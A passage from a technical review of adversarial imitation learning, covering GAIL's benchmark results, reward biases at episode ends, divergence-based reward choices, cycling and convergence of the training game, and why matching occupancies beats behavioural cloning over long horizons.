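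The humanoid was the hardest task, with 376 numbers describing each state and 17 controls. GAIL reached the expert's level with 80 demonstrations, while cloning scored only 5,661 with 240. GAIL scored slightly higher than the expert, but the expert's runs had a standard deviation of about 1,750, so this is no evidence that GAIL improved on the expert. On Ant, a four-legged robot, both feature-based methods did worse than random actions, which scored −70. They had done well on Hopper, so the problem seems to be that a fixed list of features describes some bodies better than others.

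GAIL's advantage was smaller on the three easy classic problems (cartpole, acrobot and mountain car). Several methods tied on cartpole, and feature matching was slightly ahead on mountain car with one, four and ten demonstrations. These detailed results do not quite support Ho and Ermon's statement that GAIL always beat the baselines on the three problems.

Cloning outperformed GAIL on Reacher, in which a two-jointed arm moves to a target. With four demonstrations, cloning scored −11 and GAIL scored −67, compared with −4 for the expert and −43 for random actions. A small entropy bonus ($\lambda = 0.001$) improved GAIL's score to −32. With 11 demonstrations, the gap between cloning and GAIL had mostly closed. Reacher was the only task on which Ho and Ermon used the entropy bonus, although it is essential to the theory.

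### The cost in practice

GAIL needs few demonstrations but a lot of interaction with the environment. On the humanoid task, the learner was given about 4,000 demonstrated state-action pairs and generated 75 million of its own, in 1,500 rounds of 50,000. Ho and Ermon say TRPO needs about as much interaction to train an expert from the true reward. The demonstrations therefore saved the work of writing a reward function but did not make the task quicker to learn.

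*Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) reduced the amount of practice the learner needs by an average factor of ten. GAIL discards its recorded runs after each round, whereas this method keeps them and trains on them repeatedly. The discriminator therefore compares the expert with a mixture of all the learner's past policies instead of the current one. In principle, the method should reweight each old state-action pair to correct for this, but the weights are hard to estimate, and it worked well without them.

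Ho and Ermon had also hoped to reduce the amount of practice needed by starting from a policy trained with behavioural cloning. Orsini, Raichuk and colleagues (2021) found little benefit from this in *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?*, which compared more than 50 design choices by training over 500,000 agents. The cloned policy started well but usually got worse almost immediately, because its first rewards came from an untrained discriminator.

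### Rewards that favour long or short episodes

Requiring rewards to be positive can cause problems when episodes can end. A walking robot's episode ends when it falls, and a robot arm's may end when it completes its task. Most software then stops adding up rewards, which is equivalent to a reward of zero from then on. Since $-\log(1-D)$ is always positive, the learner gains by delaying the end, whether or not the expert did. Some implementations instead use $\log D$, which is always negative and gives the learner an incentive to end the episode early.

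Kostrikov and colleagues illustrate the problem with three states. The expert goes from state 1 to state 2 and then to the goal, where the episode ends. Suppose the learner goes from 1 to 2, back to 1, to 2 again, and only then to the goal. The step from 1 to 2 makes up half of each one's behaviour, so $D$ is 1/2 and the reward is 0.69. The step to the goal makes up half of the expert's behaviour but a quarter of the learner's, so $D$ is 2/3 and the reward is 1.10. The step back never appears in the demonstrations and earns nothing. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the expert's route is worth

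$$0.69 + 0.99 \times 1.10 \approx 1.78,$$

while the learner's detour is worth

$$0.69 + 0 + 0.98 \times 0.69 + 0.97 \times 1.10 \approx 2.44.$$

Giving up the detour therefore would not increase the learner's return. The best discriminator correctly classifies the step back as something the expert never does, but the lowest reward it can assign to that step is zero.

The same bias can make a method look better than it is. Kostrikov and colleagues ran the algorithm on Hopper, a one-legged robot whose episode ends when it falls, with an untrained discriminator that always output one half, so every step earned a reward of 0.69. The learner used no demonstrations, yet it reached about a third of the expert's score and beat behavioural cloning, because staying upright longer earned more reward. On a task where a robot arm had to reach a block as quickly as possible, the bias worked against the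 learner, and GAIL's usual reward failed completely even with 600 human demonstrations.

They fix this by continuing to count rewards after the episode ends. The learner and the expert both enter an "absorbing" state, which the discriminator classifies like any other. If the expert finishes quickly, being in this state is typical of the expert and earns a high reward, so the learner also has a reason to finish. With this change, the learner soon imitated the human demonstrations on the arm tasks. Orsini and colleagues confirmed the diagnosis on a larger scale. Without absorbing states, the reward $-\log(1-D)$ did much better than the alternatives in tasks with episodes of varying length, but it lost this advantage when absorbing states were added.

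### Other divergences and other rewards

Jensen–Shannon is one of a family called $f$-divergences, which have the form

$$D_f(\rho_E \,\|\, \rho_\pi) = \sum_{s,a} \rho_\pi(s,a)\, f\!\left(\frac{\rho_E(s,a)}{\rho_\pi(s,a)}\right),$$

where $f$ is convex and $f(1) = 0$. Ho and Ermon's appendix shows how to derive a fee on rewards from other classification losses, each of which leads to a divergence of this kind. In practice there is a shortcut. The best discriminator already contains the ratio of the two occupancies, because

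$$\ell = \log \frac{D}{1-D} = \log \frac{\rho_E}{\rho_\pi}.$$

This quantity, called the logit, is positive where the expert goes more often than the learner. A designer can therefore train the discriminator as before and change only the formula that turns $\ell$ into a reward. The last column of the table shows the results of applying four such formulas to the learner whose preferences were the reverse of the expert's.

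| Method | Reward | Divergence | Rewards in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAIL | $-\log(1-D) = \log(1 + e^{\ell})$ | Jensen–Shannon | 1.61, 0.22 |
| GAIL variant | $\log D = -\log(1 + e^{-\ell})$ | One with no common name | −0.22, −1.61 |
| AIRL | $\ell$ | Reverse KL | 1.39, −1.39 |
| FAIRL | $-\ell e^{\ell}$ | Forward KL | −5.55, 0.35 |

Forward KL, $\mathrm{KL}(\rho_E \,\|\, \rho_\pi)$, is infinite if the learner never does something that the expert does. Reverse KL, $\mathrm{KL}(\rho_\pi \,\|\, \rho_E)$, is infinite if the learner does something that the expert never does. Fu, Luo and Levine developed adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL) to learn rewards that would transfer to new environments. *TAD* (2026) applies AIRL's logit reward to robot policies that learn from the recorded behaviour of a teacher model.

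Ghasemipour, Zemel and Gu (2019), in *A Divergence Minimization Perspective on Imitation Learning Methods*, identified AIRL with reverse KL and designed FAIRL for forward KL. In the example, FAIRL's rewards seem the wrong way round, since they penalise the action the expert prefers. The formula makes the learner's average reward, −0.83 here, equal to minus the divergence for its current policy. But the rewards depend on the policy, and a learner that treated them as fixed would move even further from the expert. Ghasemipour and colleagues suggest that the learner first spreads out over rarely visited behaviour and then concentrates on what the expert usually does. FAIRL did about as well as AIRL on their four simulated robots, but much worse than the other forms when Orsini and colleagues tried it.

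Ghasemipour and colleagues tried forward KL to test whether the direction of the divergence explains why behavioural cloning does badly with few demonstrations. Cloning also minimises a forward KL divergence, but only between action probabilities in the states that the expert visited. If the direction were the cause, FAIRL should have done badly too. With four demonstrations on HalfCheetah, cloning scored −62, FAIRL 7,924 and AIRL 8,043. They concluded that the adversarial methods do better because they also match the states that the expert visits. They also replaced the demonstrations with hand-specified target distributions. A simulated arm learned to push an object, though not very well, from points and lines that a short program had drawn in space.

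The choice of divergence matters most when the policy cannot match the expert exactly. *Imitation Learning as f-Divergence Minimization* (Ke, Choudhury and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a racing driver who passes an obstacle on the left half the time and on the right half the time. Suppose the learner can choose only between a policy that always goes left and one that goes left 30% of the time, right 30% and straight into the obstacle 40%.

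| | Always left | Blurred |
|---|---|---|
| Forward KL | Infinite | 0.51 |
| Jensen–Shannon | 0.43 | 0.33 |
| Reverse KL | 0.69 | Infinite |

The blurred policy, which sometimes crashes, scores better under forward KL and Jensen–Shannon, because always going left omits half of what the expert does. The safe policy scores better only under reverse KL, though it would also do so under Jensen–Shannon if the blurred policy crashed more than half the time. A policy flexible enough to go left or right with equal probability would avoid the problem, because its divergence from the expert would be zero under all three measures.

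Ke and colleagues found the same pattern on a small grid with a dangerous centre. Their tests on simulated robots were less conclusive. The experts in those tests did the task in only one way, and both GAIL and the reverse KL method often got stuck until the team mixed in some of the true reward, which a real imitator would not have. Arumugam, Dey and colleagues (2020), in *Reparameterized Variational Divergence Minimization for Stable Imitation*, also encountered numerical instability when they minimised $f$-divergences by reinforcement learning. *f-GAIL* (2020) learned a divergence from the $f$-divergence family during training instead of using one chosen by hand.

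### Human demonstrations

Most of these experiments used synthetic demonstrations, which come from another trained policy and are easy to produce and score. Orsini and colleagues compared synthetic demonstrations with human ones on two tasks for a simulated five-fingered hand, opening a door and hammering a nail. With absorbing states, AIRL's reward was best for every set of synthetic demonstrations, while GAIL's original reward was best for the human ones. Giving the discriminator the expert's actions as well as the states usually helped with synthetic demonstrations and hurt with human ones. Human demonstrations also worked better with smaller discriminators and stronger regularisation, probably because a large discriminator can recognise a person's incidental habits.

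People pause to think, and their choices may depend on more than the current state. The people in these demonstrations could also stop when they considered the task done, while the learner always had to continue for 200 steps. The learner may therefore have been unable to match the demonstrations exactly. Orsini and colleagues suspect that this favoured GAIL's reward, because Jensen–Shannon divergence bounds the penalty for visiting a state that the expert never visits, while reverse KL does not. Two tasks are too few to establish this explanation, but they are enough to cast doubt on rankings based only on synthetic demonstrations.

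Some of the largest effects in the study came from details outside the theory. Rescaling the observations to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 often mattered more than the choice of reward or reinforcement learning algorithm, and could help or hurt depending on the task. Dropout and weight decay, two standard ways to keep a classifier from overfitting, often worked about as well as techniques designed for adversarial training. On the four easiest robot tasks, the discriminator needed no regularisation.

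### Searching for a better reward automatically

Chirra, Teoh and colleagues (2025), in *On Discovering Algorithms for Adversarial Imitation Learning*, stopped deriving the reward from a divergence and searched for it. They began with the four formulas in the table above. In each generation, a language model, GPT-4.1-mini, received pairs of formulas as computer code, together with their scores, and wrote new ones that combined or modified them. The program then trained a policy with each new formula and measured how far its behaviour ended up from the expert's. The measure was the Wasserstein distance, the least total movement needed to turn one set of points into the other. The search tested 200 formulas in three hours on a simplified version of the game Space Invaders. The winner was

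$$r(\ell) = \tfrac{1}{2}\, \sigma(\ell)\, \left[\tanh(\ell) + 1\right], \qquad \sigma(\ell) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\ell}}.$$

Since $\sigma(\ell)$ is $D$, the formula simplifies to $D^3 / (D^2 + (1-D)^2)$. It always lies between 0 and 1, and in the one-state example it gives rewards of 0.75 and 0.01.

Chirra and colleagues attribute the new formula's success to how little reward it gives for poor behaviour. During training, a large share of the learner's pairs have logits between −1 and 0, with a long tail reaching about −2, a level the team associates with nearly random play. At −2, GAIL's reward is 0.13, or 18% of its value at a perfect match, while the new formula's reward is 0.002, less than 1% of its value at a match. A learner using GAIL's reward can therefore collect a fair amount by acting at random, which makes it harder to tell which actions are worth repeating.

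On Space Invaders, the new formula brought the learner 20% closer to the expert than GAIL did and raised its score by 12.5%. It also beat the older formulas on two other games and on most measures across a set of simulated robots, although AIRL had a slightly higher median on the robots. It still worked with a reinforcement learning algorithm that the search had not used. The advantage depended on how the discriminator was regularised. With the method used in the search, the new formula averaged 0.85 over three games and GAIL averaged 0.73, where 1 is the expert's score. With no regularisation, the new formula averaged 0.80 and GAIL 0.85.

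The new formula does not correspond to any $f$-divergence, so there is no proof that a learner using it would match the expert. Its rewards are also always positive, and the team let the games vary in length. This may partly explain why it outperformed AIRL, whose mostly negative rewards probably encouraged the learner to end games early. It does not explain why the formula outperformed GAIL, whose rewards are also positive. All the demonstrations came from trained policies, so the formula has not been tested on the human pauses and habits that changed the ranking in 2021.

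## Whether training reaches the game's solution

The minimax theorem guarantees that the game between policy and reward has an equilibrium, but doesn't provide a procedure for reaching it. Training can circle the equilibrium forever or converge to a different point.

### A learner that never settles

Suppose there is one state, and the expert chooses actions A and B equally often. The learner starts by always choosing A. The best discriminator then assigns a probability of 1/3 that A came from the expert and a probability of 1 that B did, because only the expert chooses B. Under GAIL's reward, A earns 0.41 and B earns an unlimited amount, so the learner's best response is to choose B every time. The next discriminator reverses the two rewards, and the learner goes back to A. The learner alternates forever, although its average behaviour matches the expert's exactly.

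This game has an equilibrium, in which the learner chooses each action half the time and the discriminator always outputs one half. But both actions earn 0.69 there, so every policy is a best response and nothing keeps the learner at the equilibrium. If it drifted to 51% A, it would respond to the next discriminator by switching entirely to B.

Even the learner's average matches the expert only because the expert has no preference. If the expert chose A 80% of the time, the same learner would still alternate, because the action it had just neglected would always earn more reward. Its average would be 50% A.

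Smaller steps do not cure the problem. Let $x$ be the learner's probability of choosing A minus one half, and let $w$ be the amount by which the reward for A exceeds the reward for B. If both players adjust gradually, the simplest version of the game is

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = w, \qquad \frac{dw}{dt} = -x.$$

The learner moves towards the action with the higher reward, and the reward player lowers the reward of whichever action the learner overuses. When both adjust continuously, $x^2 + w^2$ stays constant, so $(x, w)$ travels round a circle centred on the equilibrium. When both update simultaneously in discrete steps of size $\eta$, each round multiplies the distance from the equilibrium by $\sqrt{1+\eta^2}$. At $\eta = 0.1$, the distance doubles about every 140 rounds.

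*Cycles in adversarial regularized learning* (Mertikopoulos, Papadimitriou and Piliouras, 2017) proved that such cycling is normal for a large family of learning rules, including multiplicative weights and gradient descent. The result applies to the rules in continuous time, in zero-sum games whose equilibrium gives every option some probability, such as matching pennies. Almost every run returns arbitrarily close to its starting point, infinitely often. Each player's average regret shrinks in inverse proportion to time, so a player can have almost no average regret while its strategy keeps cycling.

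### Why the average policy has a guarantee

Low regret is nevertheless enough for the average. Write $u(\pi, R)$ for the learner's lead over the expert under the reward $R$. After $T$ rounds, let $\bar\pi$ be the mixed policy that picks each past policy with equal probability, and let $\bar R$ be the average of the past rewards. Then

$$\max_{\pi} u(\pi, \bar R) - \min_{R} u(\bar\pi, R) = \text{Regret}^{\text{learner}}_T + \text{Regret}^{\text{reward}}_T.$$

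The left side is the total that the two players could gain by switching away from their average strategies, and it is zero only at an equilibrium. The equation holds because the payoff is linear in the reward, so a policy's lead under $\bar R$ is the average of its leads under the past rewards. The best such average exceeds what the learner actually won by the learner's regret. The same argument applies to the reward player, and the amount actually won cancels when the two results are added. *From Average-Iterate to Last-Iterate Convergence in Games* (Cai, Luo and colleagues, 2025) extends this classic result to networks of players.

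The alternating learner falls outside the guarantee because its opponent, the reward player, has high regret. Each new reward penalizes the learner's previous action, but the learner has by then switched to the action that now has a high reward. The reward player therefore loses every round, whereas it would have lost nothing by keeping the reward constant.

### Why neural training usually keeps the last policy

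Syed and Schapire could return a mixed policy because they had a manageable number of policies. A neural network may go through thousands of versions during training. Storing them all and drawing one for each episode is awkward, and the early versions are poor. The formula that turns a mixture into a single policy does not help much either, because it requires the occupancy of every version in every state. People usually keep only the final network.

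Averaging the networks' parameters does not average their behaviour. In the example of the racing driver who passes an obstacle on either side, a policy might have a single parameter, the steering angle, with −1 passing on the left and 1 passing on the right. An equal mixture of these two policies passes safely, sometimes on the left and sometimes on the right, but the policy with the average parameter, 0, drives into the obstacle. The loss is therefore low at −1 and 1 but high at 0, so it is not convex in the parameter. Averaging the two policies' occupancy measures avoids this problem, because the result is the occupancy measure of the mixture, where the loss is also low.

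*Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) calls non-convexity in the parameters the root cause of cycling in generative adversarial networks. That seems too strong, since play also cycles in matching pennies, where the payoff is linear in each player's probabilities. The separate problem with losing convexity is that it removes the argument that the average policy is good and can create resting points that are not solutions.

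In games with linear payoffs, several methods make the last strategy converge. In one, called optimism, each player counts the most recent payoffs twice, as a guess at what the opponent will do next. The last strategy of optimistic multiplicative weights converges, but Cai and colleagues cite a proof that convergence can be arbitrarily slow. Another method adds a penalty to the payoff, which gives quick convergence to the solution of a slightly different game. In a third, found by Cai and colleagues, each player plays the running average of the strategies that an ordinary learning method would have chosen, so the last strategy is the average by construction. The player uses the linearity of the payoffs to work out what the ordinary method would have observed. With $d$ options per player, the error after $T$ rounds is of order $\log d / T$. This method does not carry over directly to networks,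 because a network cannot easily play the average of its earlier versions.

### What convergence proofs assume

The first results for GAIL itself were modest. In *On Computation and Generalization of Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2020), Chen, Wang and colleagues proved that gradient methods reach a stationary solution if the reward belongs to a class of smooth functions called kernel functions. At a stationary solution, neither player can make a first-order improvement with a small change. Such a solution need not be an equilibrium, and the learner may still imitate poorly.

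*Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning with Neural Networks* (2020) proved convergence to the global optimum when both the policy and the reward are neural networks. The proof needs restrictive conditions. Guan, Xu and Liang (2020) explain in *When Will Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning Algorithms Attain Global Convergence* that the environment must have a kind of linear structure, and the networks must be so wide that they behave almost like linear functions. Some error remains if the networks cannot represent the solution.

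Guan and colleagues themselves allow any finite environment that meets a mild mixing condition. In return, they require the payoff to be strongly concave in the reward's parameters, which means that it curves downwards by at least a fixed amount in every direction. A penalty on large parameters can supply this curvature. The circling example shows why it helps. With a penalty of $\tfrac{1}{2}\mu w^2$ on the reward player, the second equation becomes

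$$\frac{dw}{dt} = -x - \mu w,$$

and the circle turns into an inward spiral. For $\mu = 0.2$, each lap brings the pair about half as far from the equilibrium as the last. The algorithm that Guan and colleagues analyse also gives the reward player many updates for every update of the policy. In the example, this removes even the spiral, and the learner moves straight towards one half.

They bound the average, over all rounds, of each policy's own worst-case loss. This is stronger than a bound on the mixed policy. In the cycle between A and B, the mixture is perfect but every individual policy is bad, so the bound rules out cycling that never dies down. This average falls as $1/\sqrt{T}$ for most of the methods they study, and as $1/T$ for TRPO with an entropy bonus.

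The policy problem is non-convex, but the proof shows that it has no suboptimal stationary points: wherever the loss is above its minimum, some small change to the policy reduces it by a proportionate amount. For three of the four methods, this result requires the policy to be a table with a separate entry for each state and action. The fourth allows a smooth network, but leaves an error that depends on how well the network can represent improvements to the policy. A large penalty allows a bigger gap between the learner and the expert, while a small one provides little curvature, so the learner must take smaller steps.

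Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Benefits of Regularization*, penalise the squares of the reward player's rewards and the learner's departure from a reference policy, which can be a behavioural clone. With $K$ practice episodes and $N$ demonstrations, the distance from equilibrium is of order $1/K + 1/N$, up to logarithmic factors. Halving the error therefore takes about twice as much data, compared with four times as much under earlier bounds for general function classes.

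This result holds for the penalised game. Zhou and colleagues note that it does not give the same rate for the imitation gap, and that known lower bounds rule out such a rate in general when the expert's policy is stochastic. They also assume that the reward class is convex, which a set of neural networks with a fixed architecture usually is not, and that the learner's value functions can represent the result of every planning step. Their bound on the amount of practice needed grows with the fifth power of the episode's length, a factor of $10^{15}$ for a robot task of 1,000 steps. The algorithm returns a mixture of all $K$ policies, not the last one.

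The same mismatch appears in work on language models. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Your Self-Play Algorithm is Secretly an Adversarial Imitator*, prove that the average of a model's successive versions approaches equilibrium at a rate of $1/\sqrt{K}$ over $K$ iterations. They acknowledge that the theorem does not cover the final version, which is the one people evaluate.

### Damping the discriminator

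Luo, Pearce and colleagues (2024), in *C-GAIL*, analysed GAIL's training using control theory, the study of how to steer a changing system to a target and hold it there. They wrote the training as a pair of differential equations, one for the discriminator and one for the policy, and found that it does not stay at the desired point, where the policy equals the expert's and $D$ is one half everywhere. Nothing changes the discriminator at that point, but the entropy bonus still pushes the policy towards more random behaviour.

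A larger bonus pushes the solution further from the expert. For the expert who chooses the first of two actions 80% of the time, a bonus of $\lambda = 0.1$ moves GAIL's solution to about 76%. With $\lambda = 0.001$, the value that improved GAIL's score on Reacher, the solution is 79.96%. The bonus therefore explains why training might stop a little short of the expert, but not why it oscillates. In the circling example, the bonus would damp the oscillation.

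Luo and colleagues then designed a controller, an extra term in each equation that pulls the system towards the desired point. They proved that training converges if it starts close enough, but only in a "one-step" version of the problem, which ignores the effect of actions on later states. The policy's controller also contains the expert's action probabilities, which are exactly what the learner is trying to find out. The practical method, C-GAIL, drops that half and keeps the discriminator's, which amounts to subtracting

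$$\frac{k}{2}\left(D(s,a) - \frac{1}{2}\right)^2$$

from the discriminator's score on both kinds of data. This version has no convergence guarantee, even in the one-step problem.

The penalty still worked well. Luo and colleagues added it to Discriminator-Actor-Critic, the version of GAIL that reuses old data, and trained five simulated robots from four demonstrations each. Training converged five times as fast on Hopper, and the swings in Ant's score shrank about tenfold. On all five robots, the final Wasserstein distance between the learner's states and the expert's was less than half what it was without the penalty. Adding the penalty to the original GAIL raised Ant's average score from 2,087 to 2,411, level with the expert's 2,408. On the other four tasks, GAIL was already within about 5% of the expert, and the penalty mainly reduced the variation between runs.

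Measuring states is important because a penalty that draws $D$ towards one half will smooth the training curves whether or not the learner improves. The GAIL agent in *KlaskTron-IL* trained smoothly but played poorly. Its training used several stabilising techniques, including freezing the discriminator at times.

### Training against past policies as well

Another remedy is to train the discriminator against everything the learner has done so far, instead of its latest policy alone. In the example of the expert who chooses A 80% of the time, a learner that best-responds will now choose A whenever its past share of A is below 80%, and B whenever it is above. If it starts with A, it then plays B, A, A and A, and its share of A over the five rounds is exactly 80%. The latest policy still chooses only A or only B, so if the last policy is the one kept, the learner must also change gradually.

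Kostrikov and colleagues reused old data mainly to reduce the practice the learner needed, but others do it partly to keep training stable. *ADP* (2026), a method for teaching humanoid robots to walk, takes the discriminator's examples of the learner's behaviour from a store of earlier runs. *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) stores past reasoning traces for the same purpose, and updates the discriminator several times for each policy update.

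Ma, Lahrichi and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation*, tested the idea directly at Meta AI. In their experiments a small language model, the student, learns to imitate the written answers of a larger one, the teacher. The discriminator gives each answer a score, and training pushes the teacher's score above the student's for the same prompt. Let $\tau(y \mid x)$ be the probability that the teacher gives answer $y$ to prompt $x$, and let $q(y \mid x)$ be the corresponding probability for the "negatives", the student answers in the discriminator's training data. They proved that the best possible score is

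$$r^*(x,y) = \log \frac{\tau(y \mid x)}{q(y \mid x)} + c(x),$$

where $c(x)$ is the same for every answer to a prompt. This is the logit from the previous section, except that $q$ need not be the current student. Whoever chooses the negatives therefore also chooses the reward.

In their example, the teacher gives answer A 80% of the time and B 20%, while the current student does the reverse. When all the negatives come from the current student, A's score exceeds B's by $\log 16 \approx 2.77$. If half the negatives instead come from a pool of answers by recent versions of the student, which gave A and B equally often, the negatives are 35% A and 65% B, and the gap falls to 2.01. The reward is still higher for A, but it depends less on the latest version of the student.

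The pool also biases the reward, because the discriminator no longer compares the teacher with the current student alone. Suppose that the student in this example now matches the teacher exactly, while the pool is still half A and half B. Fresh negatives would give a gap of 0, and the student could stop. Mixing in the pool makes the negatives 65% A and 35% B, which leaves a gap of 0.77 in favour of A and rewards the student for producing A more often than the teacher does. Ma and colleagues train the student with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that samples several answers to a prompt and rescales their scores to a standard spread. With only two kinds of answer, a gap of 0.77 therefore has the same effect on training as one of 2.77. Pooling makes a difference only if it changes the order or relative spacing of the scores, which requires at least three kinds of answer or a gap that vanishes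 or changes sign.

Ma and colleagues prove that pooling lowers the reward's average squared error if it reduces the variance by more than the square of the bias, but they assume the reduction in variance rather than derive it. The bias should be small if the student changes slowly compared with the pool. Their pool changes quickly because it holds only the 4,096 most recent comparisons, enough for 16 of the 748 updates. Pooling can therefore keep the discriminator from forgetting a mistake that the student made a few updates ago, but not one from early in training.

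The experiment used two students, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and 192,014 answers from GPT-5 Chat. Each student had one pass of ordinary supervised training, then two passes of adversarial training. One version of the adversarial training used only fresh negatives, and the other drew half of each discriminator batch from the pool. Pooled comparisons replaced fresh ones, so both versions used the same number of comparisons and discriminator updates. The student always learned from fresh answers. Three other language models then judged the students' answers on four sets of prompts. In the table, 50 means the judge rated the student's answers level with the reference answers.

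| Student and judge | Before training | Fresh negatives | With the pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, judged by Qwen2.5-72B | 48.1 | 48.7 | 49.9 |
| Qwen, judged by Qwen3.5-27B | 41.5 | 42.6 | 43.9 |
| Qwen, judged by Gemma-3-27B | 42.4 | 45.1 | 47.0 |
| Llama, judged by Qwen2.5-72B | 46.0 | 48.1 | 49.1 |
| Llama, judged by Qwen3.5-27B | 37.5 | 41.6 | 42.7 |
| Llama, judged by Gemma-3-27B | 39.8 | 43.1 | 45.1 |

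The pool added between 1.0 and 2.0 points on average and improved results in all 24 combinations of student, judge and prompt set. These 24 results are not independent because the judges scored the same answers, and each method had only three training runs per student. But the gains are sizeable compared with those from adversarial training itself. With the first judge, fresh negatives improved the Qwen student by 0.6 points, and the pool added about 1.1 more.

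The evidence on stability is weaker because it comes from a single run of each method. Before each update, the team measured how often the discriminator scored the teacher's answer above a fresh answer from the student. This accuracy fell below 50% six times in 748 updates with fresh negatives, and once with the pool. Its standard deviation was 0.087 with fresh negatives and 0.068 with the pool. Because the two students were giving different answers, the steadier accuracy with the pool may partly reflect a steadier student.

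The discriminator's average accuracy at telling student from teacher was 89% with fresh negatives and 90% with the pool. It would be 50% at the game's equilibrium, so both students improved without reaching that point.

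## How the game compares with copying actions directly

Behavioural cloning has none of these training difficulties, because it fits one network to a fixed set of examples and has no opponent. Yet with few demonstrations, it did far worse than the game on most of Ho and Ermon's simulated robots. The usual explanation is that a small error takes the learner into a situation the expert never demonstrated, where it makes more errors. This happens in some tasks, but a 2024 analysis showed that it is less general than researchers had assumed.

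### How small errors compound

Work on this question usually assumes episodes of fixed length instead of discounting future rewards. The horizon $H$ is the number of steps in an episode, and each step earns a reward between 0 and 1.

Suppose a car earns 1 for every step on the road and nothing in the ditch, which it cannot leave. The expert never drives into the ditch. A cloned policy steers correctly on the road, except that at each step it has a small probability $\epsilon$ of steering into the ditch. Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning*, work out the cost informally. The first error comes at step $t$ with probability $\epsilon(1-\epsilon)^{t-1}$, and it costs the car that step and all later ones, $H-t+1$ in total. The expected loss is

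$$\sum_{t=1}^{H} \epsilon(1-\epsilon)^{t-1}(H-t+1) \;\le\; \frac{\epsilon H(H+1)}{2}.$$

With $\epsilon = 0.001$, the car loses 4.9 points on average in an episode of 100 steps and 18.8 in one of 200, so doubling the length almost quadruples the loss. This quadratic growth is called compounding error. If each error affected only the step on which it happened, the losses would be 0.1 and 0.2. Cloning's training loss is a poor predictor of compounding error because it measures errors only in states that the expert visited, which do not include the ditch.

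### Learning the right action without an example

Matching occupancies does penalize time in the ditch, because the expert spent that time elsewhere. Xu and colleagues show the effect in a two-step example, adapted here to the car. The car starts in the left or right lane with equal probability. The correct action earns a reward of 1 and keeps the car on the road, again in either lane with equal probability. The wrong action earns nothing and puts it in the ditch. Two demonstrations both happen to start in the left lane, and one ends in the left lane and the other in the right.

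The policy may follow a different rule at each step, so the data contain no guidance for a cloned policy that starts in the right lane. It chooses at random there, so it picks the wrong action in a quarter of all episodes and loses 2 points each time, giving an imitation gap of 0.5.

Let $\beta$ be the probability that an occupancy-matching learner takes the correct action when it starts in the right lane. At the first step, $\beta$ doesn't affect the match, because the learner starts in the right lane half the time whatever it does, and the demonstrations never start there. At the second step, the car is in the ditch with probability $(1-\beta)/2$. The absolute differences between the learner's occupancies and the demonstrated ones add up to $2 - \beta$, which is smallest at $\beta = 1$. The learner therefore takes the correct action every time, even though it has never seen an example of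 it, and its gap is 0.

The calculation requires knowing where each action leads, either from a model of the environment or from practice in it.

Xu and colleagues compared the two methods on the one-legged robot Hopper and on an artificial task with 19 good states and one dead end. Each learner had a single demonstration. The table gives the imitation gap.

| Steps per episode | Hopper: cloning | Hopper: matching | Dead end: cloning | Dead end: matching |
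|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3 | 16 | 98.9 | 0.7 |
| 500 | 571 | −6 | 498.9 | 0.7 |
| 1,000 | 2,543 | 33 | 998.9 | 0.7 |
| 2,000 | 6,241 | −32 | 1,998.9 | 0.7 |

In the dead-end task, cloning loses almost as many points as possible, while the matching learner loses less than one point however long the episode is. On Hopper, the two methods perform about equally at 100 steps, but cloning falls behind as episodes get longer.

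### Three kinds of quantity to match

Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2021), in *Of Moments and Matching*, traced this difference to what the learner's opponent is able to compare. They describe imitation as matching moments, meaning the expected totals of certain functions along the expert's path. Feature expectations are one example. Their classification rests on two ways of writing the imitation gap. Let $Q^{\pi}(s,a)$ be the reward to expect from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following policy $\pi$ afterwards. Then

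$$V(\pi_E) - V(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{H} Q^{\pi}(s_t, a_t) - \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi}\, Q^{\pi}(s_t, a)\right]$$

$$\phantom{V(\pi_E) - V(\pi)} = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{H} \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi_E}\, Q^{\pi_E}(s_t, a) - Q^{\pi_E}(s_t, a_t)\right].$$

The first line measures, at each state on the expert's path, how much worse the learner's action would have been if the learner took all the later actions. The second line measures, at each state on the learner's path, how much better the expert's action would have been if the expert then took over. The true $Q$ is unknown in both cases, so an opponent chooses the least favourable one from a class. In a third approach, the game between policy and reward, the opponent chooses a reward and compares whole paths.

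| The opponent chooses | Needed besides demonstrations | Order of the imitation gap | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| A reward | Practice in the environment | $\epsilon H$ | GAIL |
| The learner's $Q$ | Nothing | $\epsilon H^2$ | Behavioural cloning |
| The expert's $Q$ | Practice, and an expert who answers questions | $\epsilon c H$ | DAgger |

In DAgger (Ross et al., 2011), the learner acts and the expert says what it would have done in each state the learner reaches. The constant $c$ depends on how costly mistakes are. The error $\epsilon$ is the opponent's largest average advantage per step, after scaling the functions in each class to a similar range. Cloning has a second factor of $H$ because a $Q$ can be as large as $H$, while a reward for one step is at most 1.

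Suppose a policy drives into the ditch on the first step of one episode in ten and is otherwise perfect, with $H = 100$. It loses about 10 points per episode on average. A method that checks only actions measures an error of 0.001, the fraction of steps on the expert's path where the policy acts wrongly. A reward player can penalise every step spent in the ditch, so the error in the game is about 0.1 per step. Either method could return this policy, and it would drive equally badly. The game has the better guarantee because a small error in the game rules out more bad policies.

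Swamy and colleagues also proved that no algorithm can improve on the orders in the first two rows without using more information or making further assumptions.

### Whether the expert could recover

The constant $c$ in the last row measures recoverability. A problem is $c$-recoverable if

$$\left|\, Q(s,a) - \mathbb{E}_{a' \sim \pi_E}\, Q(s,a') \,\right| < c$$

for every state $s$, every action $a$ and every $Q$ that the expert could have under an allowed reward. Roughly, $c$ is the number of steps that the expert would need to make up for one arbitrary action. If a car on the verge can steer straight back onto the road, $c$ is about 1. If it ends up in a ditch for good, $c$ is about $H$.

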